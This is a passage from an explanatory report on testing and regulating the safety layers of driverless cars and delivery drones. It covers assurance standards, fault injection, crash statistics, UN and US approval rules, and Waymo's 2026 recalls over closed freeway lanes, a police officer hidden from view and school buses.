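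Under that description, the driver has a difficult task. A driver approaching a red light expects the car to slow, and may not realise that it won't until it has passed the last point at which normal braking would stop it in time. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, that point is 67 metres before the stop line. With only a second or two before harder braking becomes necessary, the driver has to decide whether the software is braking late or not at all.

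Working out who was in control can also be hard after a crash. In July 2026, Campbell (2026) reported a fatal crash in which the driver had overridden the software, in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. NHTSA is also investigating that crash. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes from federal filings, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. A filing that lists the system as engaged does not show that it caused the crash, and redactions in the public records make it hard for outsiders to find out whether it did. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the low-visibility investigation were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

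### Fewer interventions and looser monitoring

While these investigations continued, Tesla changed how it monitors drivers. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for version 15, which began reaching customers in November 2026. Tesla claims that critical interventions are now 25 times rarer. According to the notes, the camera can now monitor drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, and monitoring is less strict in the faster driving profiles.

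Tesla has not published the data behind the 25-fold figure. If the figure is accurate, the new version could be safer even with less attentive drivers. Suppose drivers used to miss one necessary intervention in 100 and now miss one in ten. With interventions needed 25 times less often, crashes would fall by 60 per cent. If drivers came to miss one in three, crashes would rise by a third. Whether crashes fall depends on how drivers behave after months without a failure, which a count of interventions does not measure.

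Relaxing the checks at higher speeds is harder to defend, because the car covers more ground during each second of inattention and hits harder if the driver is late. The driver also remains the only fallback for many failures. (Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and its certification is the subject of a separate audit, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).)

The number of drivers in this position is growing. Musk told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). At least twelve EU countries allow FSD under the name Tesla Assisted Driving, and Musk hopes for EU-wide approval within the month. That approval needs the support of 15 member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. Regulators there can examine the driver monitoring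 before they approve FSD, so Tesla may have to keep stricter settings in Europe than in the United States.

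## Testing the safety layer against technical standards

The safety layer of a driverless car or delivery drone has to handle far more situations than anyone could stage on a track, so an assessor needs several kinds of evidence. It makes sense to ask for them in this order:

1. **Requirements:** what the layer must prevent, and in which conditions.
2. **Proof or analysis of the backup:** whether the fallback manoeuvre works from every state in which the monitor might trigger it.
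3. **Simulation:** how often the layer succeeds in thousands of dangerous situations.
4. **Fault injection:** whether the layer still works when engineers deliberately break something.
5. **Track or flight tests:** whether the real vehicle behaves like the simulated one.
6. **Supervised operation:** how the layer behaves in ordinary traffic or airspace while a trained person can still take over.

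### Requirements and proof

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269, 2021) covers runtime assurance in aircraft and uses two limits. The vehicle must never cross the *predefined bounds*, and the layer has failed if it does. The *trigger threshold* lies inside those bounds so that the backup has room to act. For the drone in the geofence example, the bound could be the outer fence and the trigger the inner one, 75 metres inside it. An assessor should ask for both limits and the calculation that connects them.

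In *ASTM F3269*, a paper written while the current edition of the standard was still a draft, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain how to look for gaps in the safety layer. At every operating point, the aircraft needs a monitor that can detect a problem and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid operation there.

A delivery drone whose only fallback for a loss of thrust is a parachute is unprotected near the ground, where it is too low for the parachute to open in time. The operator can't forbid flight at those heights, so the designer needs to add another fallback, such as enough spare motors to keep the drone flying if one fails.

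Nagarajan and colleagues also say that the layer needs the same assurance level as the function it bounds. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the backup all need the most demanding assurance level. The backup may fly less well than the autopilot, but it must be safe wherever the autopilot operates.

A proof that the backup works depends on its assumptions, and the assessor should ask for a measurement of each. For the robotaxi's stopping-distance rule, the list might look like this:

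| Assumption | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 7 m/s² | Tests on wet roads, with a full load, hot brakes and worn tyres |
| The delay is at most 0.3 seconds | The longest measured time from sensor reading to braking, with the computer fully loaded |
| The distance to the obstacle is correct | A comparison of the perception software's output with surveyed positions |
| The obstacle is not approaching | A separate rule for oncoming traffic and people who walk towards the car |

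ASTM also requires an *input manager*, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses it. One method is to compare a reading with a model of how the vehicle behaves. If a drone's height reading dropped from 66 metres to zero in a tenth of a second, the drone would have to be falling at 660 metres per second, so the software could reject the reading. An error that grew slowly would be much harder to catch.

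### From simulation to supervised operation

A useful simulation runs each dangerous situation twice, once with the layer on and once with it off. The comparison shows which crashes the layer prevents and which, if any, it causes. The assessor should choose some of the situations, because a company that picks them all may end up tuning the layer to its own test.

Track and flight tests are too few to measure a low failure rate, but they can show whether the simulator is accurate. If the simulated car stops in 12 metres and the real one takes 14, engineers have to correct the simulator and repeat the simulated tests.

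In supervised operation, the layer can first run in *shadow mode*, recording the overrides it would have made without carrying them out. This is a safe way to count false alarms in real traffic, but it doesn't test the switch to the backup, so the layer also has to make some real overrides before release. The supervisor has to stay attentive throughout, which the operator in the Tempe crash did not.

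### Stopping a motor on purpose

Amazon has described two fault-injection tests of its MK30 delivery drone. In one, software stops one of the motors, and the drone has to stay in the air and return to its launch site. In the other, engineers disable the main flight computer, and a backup computer has to take control and bring the drone back. Amazon says it runs both tests repeatedly at different points in a flight, including just after launch and during delivery. Timing matters because a drone that lurches when a motor stops has much less room to recover at 4 metres than at 60.

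These are company claims, and Amazon gives no count of attempts or failures for either test. Neither test reproduces the false altitude reading behind the crashes of December 2024. A backup computer with the same software and the same reading would probably have cut the motors too. The assessor should therefore ask for tests with false data as well as broken parts. Some examples:

| Fault to inject | When | The layer passes if |
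|---|---|---|
| A false height reading of zero | During a descent, at 60 metres | The motors keep running |
| A pedestrian deleted from the object list | Three seconds before a collision | The collision checker stops the car in time |
| A satellite position that stops updating | As the drone flies towards a geofence | The drone stops before the outer fence |
| A crash of the monitor's own program | Just before it would raise an alarm | The vehicle detects the silence and starts its fallback |
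| A power cut to the main computer | Halfway through a fallback manoeuvre | The backup computer completes the manoeuvre |

Amazon also tests the drone's ability to avoid obstacles by flying planes and helicopters toward it, and has erected a crane in its flight path. In October 2025, two MK30 drones still hit a crane in Arizona. Avoiding one crane in a test is weak evidence that the drone will avoid others, which it may approach from a different angle or in different light.

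### What each standard covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives its car standards the same main title, "Road vehicles", so engineers refer to them by number. The five standards below, three from ISO, one from UL and one from ASTM, cover different aspects of a safety layer.

| Standard | Question | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if an electrical or electronic system malfunctions? | 2018, with a new edition in draft |
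| ISO 21448 | What if everything works as designed, but the design is not good enough? | 2022, due for revision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | What if a machine-learning component gives a wrong or inadequate output? | 2024, due for revision |
| UL 4600 | Does the whole argument for the vehicle's safety hold together? | Third edition, 2023 |
| ASTM F3269 | Can a runtime layer keep an aircraft safe when its main controller is unproven? | 2021 |

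All five are voluntary. A company has to follow one only if a law, an official approval or a contract makes it binding. (Where the law requires a company to present a safety case, that duty comes from the government and not from UL.)

If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian because a short circuit disabled its brakes, the failure falls under ISO 26262, which engineers also use to rate hazards from A to D. The edition in force is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), a twelve-week vote on a draft revision of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as verification and change management, began on 14 October 2026. The draft excludes the normal performance of systems that have not malfunctioned. A robotaxi could therefore have no faults in its brakes or electronics under ISO 26262 and still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

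ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers failures caused by gaps in the specification, such as Uber's failure to allow for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and by inadequate performance, such as a camera that cannot see far enough into low sun. It applies to emergency braking and to automation from Level 1 to Level 5, and it also covers foreseeable misuse and remote assistance.

If the perception network missed the pedestrian because few people in its training images used wheelchairs, the relevant standard is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024). It focuses mainly on machine learning and describes properties that a developer can use to argue that a system is safe. It does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, so the developer still has to choose suitable tests.

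UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, covers the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case must include anything outside the vehicle that safety depends on, such as maintenance and infrastructure. UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the driving, so it does not cover whether a Level 2 driver stays alert. Its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), both self-assessment and independent assessment are used to check conformance, so a buyer or regulator should ask who checked it.

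### When both channels fail together

Suppose a vehicle has a main channel and a safety channel, and crashes only if both fail. Each fails once in 1,000 *demands*, meaning dangerous situations in which at least one channel has to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

If a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, such a cause arises once in 10,000 demands. The other failures coincide a little less than once in a million demands, so the total is about once in 10,000, a hundred times worse than if all failures were independent. Even if the engineers eliminated every failure that affects only one channel, the vehicle would crash about once in 10,000 demands.

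Engineers call these *common-cause failures*. An assessor can look for them in several places:

| Shared cause | How it can defeat both channels | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Fog hides a pedestrian from the planner and the collision checker | Tests with each sensor blocked or giving false readings |
| Map | A wrong lane edge misleads the planner and the fallback software | Runs with deliberate map errors |
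| Training set | Neither network has learned from images of people in wheelchairs | Separate training data, and results for rare kinds of road user |
| Power source | One electrical fault stops both computers | A wiring diagram, and a test that cuts each supply |
| Software update | The same new bug reaches both channels | Separate code and staggered updates |
| Requirements | Both teams assume that nobody crosses outside a crosswalk | An outside review of the assumptions |

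Amazon cites a shared power source as an example of a single point of failure that its engineers identify and design out. A shared assumption is harder to find because the software in both channels may meet all its written requirements.

Simulation can help estimate the shared fraction, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. If the planner makes 200 dangerous mistakes and the collision checker misses 20 of them, the checker's miss rate in those situations is 10 per cent. That rate matters more than the checker's miss rate on a general set of test images, because the planner would have handled most of those images correctly.

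### How many miles without a death

Testing on public roads uses the whole vehicle in real conditions, but deaths are too rare for the mileage to reveal much about their rate. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a death, an assessor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

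NHTSA estimates that the US had about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024. To show that its death rate was no higher, a robotaxi fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death, or about 395 million miles with one death. To show that its rate was ten times lower, it would have to drive 2.5 billion miles without a death.

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 200 miles a day would take nearly three and a half years to cover 250 million miles. If the company updated the software every month, each version would cover about 6 million miles. If no one died in those miles, the assessor could rule out only death rates more than about 40 times the rate for human drivers.

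The same calculation applies to drones. Amazon reported 5,166 test flights of the MK30, totalling 1,300 hours. Even if none had ended in a loss of control, the flights would show only that the rate was below about one in 430 hours. Even with a parachute, the delivery drone in the SORA example needed a rate of one in 1,000 hours.

Mileage is also a poor measure of a safety layer because the layer rarely needs to intervene. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 demands (situations where it must intervene), the assessor needs about 3,000 demands without a miss. If the planner makes a dangerous mistake once every 5,000 hours, 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would take more than four years to produce 3,000 demands. Simulation and fault injection can produce them much faster, but the test is valid only if the simulated mistakes resemble real ones.

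### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the injury rate of a large fleet can be measured. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there without a human driver.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
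|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

In the first row, Waymo had about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. It also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected.

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA and includes crashes regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because both vehicles in a collision between two human drivers contribute miles to the human total.

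Police never hear about some injury crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent go unreported and raises the human injury rate to match. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74 per cent instead of 82, so Waymo's rate is lower either way. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two rows for unreported crashes, which probably understates its advantage there.

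Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, reports that some safety advocates called an earlier release of the data incomplete. Waymo's own description of its method reveals several limits:

- The comparison group includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with recent models over 25 million miles and found 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. That answers the point about old cars, but not the one about drunk drivers.
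- The human figures do not account for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.
- The results combine many software versions, so they may not describe the latest one.
- Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If one of its cars braked suddenly and two others collided behind it, that crash would not count. The human data have the same gap.
- Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

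The reduction in injury crashes is too large for these limits to easily explain, but the comparison does not show how much the safety layer contributed. A rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles could mean that the planner creates 6.7 dangerous situations over that distance and the layer resolves 90 per cent of them, or that the planner creates 67 and the layer resolves 99 per cent. Telling these cases apart would require counting the layer's overrides and simulating what would have happened without them.

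Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent, while injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96 per cent. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Needless braking by a safety layer could cause some of them, but Waymo's summary does not separate crashes in which its car was hit from behind from those in which it hit the vehicle ahead.

Waymo uses its safety case, not the comparison, to decide whether a new software version is safe enough to release. It uses the crash record afterwards to check that process.

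### When a better driver makes the car less safe

An assessor might hope to save work by testing the two channels separately. If the controller creates *d* dangerous situations per kilometre and the monitor prevents a share *c* of the crashes, the crash rate is

*d* × (1 − *c*)

After an update to the controller, the engineers would measure *d* again but keep the old value of *c*. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed why this can fail.

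The researchers trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions during training. A separate monitor, which used no machine learning, detected obstacles with lidar and braked. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers recorded every drive without the monitor, then replayed it and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This kept an earlier false alarm from changing the drive and preventing the crash by chance.

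The table compares the second and fifth versions in scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often on its own, but 18 per cent more often with the monitor. It was also worse with the monitor at the other three traffic levels, though by only 4 per cent in the lightest traffic. An engineer who kept the second version's value of *c* would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by an average of 39 per cent across all four traffic levels.

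Suppose the monitor prevents 90 per cent of crashes in easy situations, such as a stationary car ahead, and 40 per cent in hard ones, such as a vehicle cutting in from the side.

| Controller | Easy situations | Hard situations | Share prevented | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70 | 30 | 75% | 25 |
| Update A | 10 | 30 | 53% | 19 |
| Update B | 30 | 44 | 60% | 29 |

Update A sharply lowers the monitor's success rate, but the car is safer because the controller now avoids most of the easy situations by itself. Update B makes the car less safe because the controller creates more of the hard situations. A fall in the monitor's success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the vehicle is less safe. The vehicle can become less safe only if some kind of dangerous situation becomes more common or the monitor becomes worse at handling one.

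Terrosi and colleagues stress that their numbers do not apply to real cars. Without the monitor, the simulated car crashed about once every one to three kilometres, and the monitor could not cause crashes in the experiment. The results show that the effect can occur, but not how common it is.

### What to retest after an update

Both *d* and *c* depend on the controller, so updating it can change either. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change to a machine-learning component.

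ASTM F3269 seems to contradict this. One of its stated benefits is that a manufacturer can upgrade the complex controller after the first approval with minimal change to that approval. The two positions are compatible if the layer works at every operating point, because the layer can then correct anything the controller does. But the monitor in the experiment prevented only 54 to 76 per cent of crashes. A layer that depends on learned perception will also have gaps, so its developer cannot rely on the proof alone.

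The proof of the backup itself remains valid as long as its assumptions do. The evidence to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What remains valid | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Planner or its perception network | The proof of the backup | Whole-vehicle simulation with the layer on and off, fault injection, supervised operation |
| Monitor or its threshold | Measurements of the brakes or motors | The same tests, plus a new count of false alarms |
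| Sensor or map | The formula in the decision rule | Perception tests, the search for shared causes, then the same tests as for a new planner |
| Brakes, tyres, motors or battery | Perception results | The proof with new figures, track or flight tests, then whole-vehicle simulation |

Before releasing an update, the developer should show that the complete vehicle still meets its crash-rate requirement and that no kind of dangerous situation has become more common. Checking each kind of situation can reveal a problem like Update B's even when the overall crash rate looks acceptable.

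Both checks need a large number of simulations. Suppose the old version crashes in 250 of 10,000 scenarios with the layer on, and the new one in 295 of another 10,000. This 18 per cent increase, the same as in the experiment, falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A developer who ran only 1,000 scenarios for each version would probably dismiss the difference as chance.

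## Approving and correcting driverless cars

A developer can repeat every test after an update and still be wrong about whether the car is safe, so governments check too. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs *type approval*, which means that an authority examines a driverless car before it may be sold. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal regulator NHTSA can demand a recall if the cars later prove unsafe. Companies usually carry out a driverless car recall by sending new software to the whole fleet rather than bringing the cars into a workshop, and the recall notice puts the defect and the remedy on public record.

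### Who examines the safety layer

| | Type approval | US self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | An authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case and can run its own tests | The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal standards, which do not yet cover how an automated driving system drives |
| First outsider to examine the safety layer | The approval authority | Often NHTSA, after an incident |
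| After a software update | The manufacturer may need the authority to extend the approval | The manufacturer decides whether the update is safe |
| After a failure | The authority can restrict or withdraw the approval | NHTSA can investigate and order a recall |

Type approval can expose a bad fallback before it hurts anyone. An assessor could have asked what a Cruise robotaxi would do if its software lost track of a pedestrian it had just hit, but US federal law didn't require anyone to ask before one of the cars dragged a woman along the road. Assessors can ask only about failures that someone has imagined, though, and an update may make the answers out of date. A recall starts from a failure that has happened, so investigators know what to look for, but someone may already have been hurt.

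American states can add their own checks. NHTSA does not approve driverless cars, but companies in California need permits for them from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can suspend or restrict those permits.

### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, delegates voted on two identical sets of rules because countries belong to two different agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, which do not include the United States, recognise one another's type approvals.

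Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules rely on a safety case rather than a single pass mark. The manufacturer also needs a *safety management system*, which covers the company more than the car. It sets out who is responsible for safety decisions, how staff find and reduce hazards, and what they recheck after a change. An auditor could ask who may raise an alarm threshold or add a braking delay, such as Uber's one-second delay, and what evidence that person needs.

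The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, quotes several driving requirements from the draft of January 2026:

- The system must be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".
- Its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions".
- It "shall comply with traffic rules".
- After a collision, its duties include "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer.

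Delegates amended some details of the draft before the vote.

The requirement to remain stationary would have prohibited the Cruise car's second movement. The Alliance objects that the requirement seems to assume an officer will arrive immediately, although response times vary widely across the United States. A better rule would also let the car move once there is strong evidence that nobody is underneath it.

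The UN wording "shall not cause collisions" is close to the aim of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but the UN text has no formula for deciding who caused a collision. According to the draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, SAE International proposed that the manufacturer must find the root cause of any collision the car has during the approval tests. If the automated driving system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show how it had dealt with the cause before getting approval.

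The "competent and careful" driver is also undefined. A UK proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea, using either a model of a reference driver or a set of expected behaviours. Two companies could therefore compare their cars with drivers of different ability.

Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. Under the draft guidance, they may test the car inside, at the edge of or outside its operational design domain, and may use simulation. Tests at the edge are especially useful for assessing a safety layer, because the car has to detect that it can no longer drive normally.

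The guidance is less strict about the number of tests. To explain what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers justify the number of scenarios they chose, and removed an earlier reference to statistical methods. A manufacturer that ran 30 tests without a failure could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate was below about 10 per cent.

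### Fallbacks and reports from the road

The UN texts use *mitigated risk condition* for what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules, whether or not the system relies on a person to take over.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report serious events, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when the car needs one. But in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International takes this item to require no report when a car stops in an unsafe place. On that reading, the item would not cover most of the roughly 1,600 robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco's power cut, even though some blocked emergency crews. However, the UN Regulation has a separate requirement about unreasonable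 disruption to traffic.

Cars must also store camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the Cruise crash, a recording centred on the impact would have shown the car starting to pull over, but not its last 1.8 seconds of movement.

The first edition leaves out remote assistance, which the drafting group has listed for later. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until then, a manufacturer may get approval for a car that asks a control room for help, even though no specific UN requirement sets how quickly the control room must answer.

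### When the rules take effect

UN Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin that process, and must explain why in writing if it decides it cannot adopt the text. The vote therefore did not require the United States to introduce approval before sale.

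China has moved fastest among the large markets. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721:2026, on the same day as the UN notification. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Cars must be able to change lanes during a fallback, so a design that can only stop in its lane would not comply.

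The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gave the EU its own approval procedure. The Commission later amended it to allow for automated parking systems that rely on sensors in the building as well as those that work alone. When a system relies on the building's sensors, part of the monitor may be in the building, so the safety case has to cover the building and its connection to the car.

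The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly leaves vehicles to these procedures. Its duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to vehicles covered by the type-approval laws. However, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore does not need a second approval under the AI Act for a learned collision checker, but future type-approval rules may require similar evidence on data, record-keeping and human oversight.

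### The American argument over safety cases

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the UN vote but does not want NHTSA to copy the text. By law, federal safety standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can check for itself whether a car complies. The Alliance argues that nobody can measure a "competent and careful" driver or guarantee that a system will never cause a collision, and that a review of a company's internal processes depends too much on the reviewer's judgement. It also considers the reporting threshold for injuries too low, because "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy.

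The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) wants NHTSA to go further than the UN. It recommends that companies submit their safety cases for approval before deployment, that independent experts review the cases, and that the public be able to read a summary.

The Alliance is right that "shall not cause collisions" would make a poor test. But a track test cannot show how a car handles thousands of rare situations, and a safety case is meant to fill that gap. Some functions of a safety layer would suit an American standard. For example, a tester could disable the long-range lidar at 65 miles an hour and measure whether the car slows to match its remaining sensors and then stops in a safe place. Two laboratories should get similar results. NHTSA would still need something like a safety case for errors in learned perception, which no short list of tests can cover.

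### Cars without a brake pedal

Many American standards assume a driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) covers a project that examined how 81 of them apply to unusual designs such as driverless cars. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control, so a car without pedals cannot comply with it as written.

A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, which typically covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox received one in July 2026 for its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. An exemption makes the American system more like one of prior approval, because the company has to make a case in advance and NHTSA can attach conditions. But the case is mainly about the standards the car does not meet. None of those standards covers the collision checker's decisions, so an exemption is not evidence that NHTSA has verified those decisions.

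Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals. On 4 September 2026, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification that the car meets the federal standards. Opening an audit does not mean NHTSA has found the certification to be wrong. The audit concerns compliance with the existing standards, so even a clean result would provide little information about how the car drives.

NHTSA has proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars designed without manual controls, and it also plans rules on driving behaviour. A pedal lets a person stop the car when the software fails. If NHTSA drops the requirement before it finishes the behaviour rules, federal law will no longer require that protection in these cars and will not yet require anything of the software that replaces it.

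### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 record shows how the American system works in practice. The company expanded freeway driving in 2025, and the next year its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews or police had closed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A Waymo car enters a closed section of freeway in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more do so in Phoenix, and Waymo soon limits freeway driving in similar situations |
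| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| Later in May | Waymo restricts its freeway service more widely |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board approves a recall of 3,871 cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo imposes new limits |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| Week of 9 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
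| Week of 16 November | Waymo announces a halt to freeway driving across the US |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The spring dates come from Jacobs's *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*. The autumn counts come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, published by AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site that describes the company's filings.

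CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes two causes from the June notice: some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and others were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second cause suggests that the software treated the closed lane as an escape route. Better cone detection would help with the first cause but not necessarily the second, because a planner can detect a closure and still give it too little weight.

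A collision checker would not reliably catch either mistake. A closed lane may be empty for hundreds of metres, and a trajectory through it then passes every obstacle test. The monitor needs a separate rule that a line of cones marks the edge of the drivable area, even when nothing solid is behind it.

The checker also offers less protection once the car is inside a construction zone. At 29 metres per second (65 miles an hour), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 69 metres to stop. If a worker steps out from behind a lorry 20 metres ahead, the car hits him at 26 metres per second (58 miles an hour). The safety layer therefore has to slow the car at the first signs of a construction zone. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs, with police in the distance.

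### Limits that did not hold

Waymo twice introduced limits before it had a permanent remedy, and cars entered closed lanes again both times. The April limits did not prevent seven entries in the Bay Area a month later. Those limits may have been too narrow, since the Phoenix cars had missed ramp-closure signs, whereas the Bay Area cars drove between cones. In November, the next entries came three days after the new limits.

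An interim limit should not depend on the function that has failed. If a car has to recognise a closure before it applies the limit, it will fail to apply the limit whenever it misses the closure. Waymo's later halt to freeway driving avoids this problem because the routing software can keep cars off every freeway without detecting closures. However, passengers take longer trips on streets with more pedestrians and junctions.

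The company took a similar approach to floods. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, and in May the company recalled about 3,800 cars. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that the car slowed before entering the water. The software may have detected a hazard but not classified the road as impassable. Waymo updated its maps with tighter weather restrictions, which can keep cars off a low-lying road even if they cannot judge how deep the water is.

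The freeway entries also came in clusters, with the 13 in spring happening on only three days. If the cars on each day met the same closure, a rule that took the whole fleet off that stretch after the first entry could have reduced the 13 entries to three. A person or software would have had to notice each day's first entry within minutes.

Crash reports are unlikely to provide that warning, because a car that drives through an empty construction zone has not crashed. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to the federal government, and NHTSA (2026) has asked to extend this requirement for three years in a lighter form. Waymo says it voluntarily told state and federal regulators about the spring entries. A rule requiring companies to report closed-lane entries would make regulators less dependent on voluntary reports.

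### An officer hidden from view

The second recall of 19 November concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it did. According to AutoSpies, crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

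The car detected the officer and obeyed the signal, but wrongly dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared from view. A 15-metre lorry crossing at 5 metres per second can hide a person for three seconds, so this will happen often at a busy junction.

To fix this, the car should latch the instruction, meaning it stays stopped until it detects a signal to go, however long the officer is out of sight. It also needs a way to continue if the officer has left, for example by asking a remote assistant. The assistant sees the junction through the car's cameras, though, so the car has to wait for a clear view before it sends the request.

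The UN guidance also covers officers' instructions. Under a British proposal, an automated driving system needs strategies to detect and respond to these instructions, which may include remote help or letting the officer drive the car. An approval authority could add a test based on the Waymo crash, hiding the officer from view for one, three and ten seconds after the signal and checking that the car stays still.

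Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and completed it on 6 November, six months after the crash. The recall became public two weeks later. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control. Those discussions may justify taking time over the final design, but Waymo might have been able to issue a simple interim rule much sooner, such as a longer wait after any stop signal.

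### School buses after the repair

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 cases in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped bus. In one case, a student was still in the road. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and filed a recall the following month, but the district counted at least five violations after the update.

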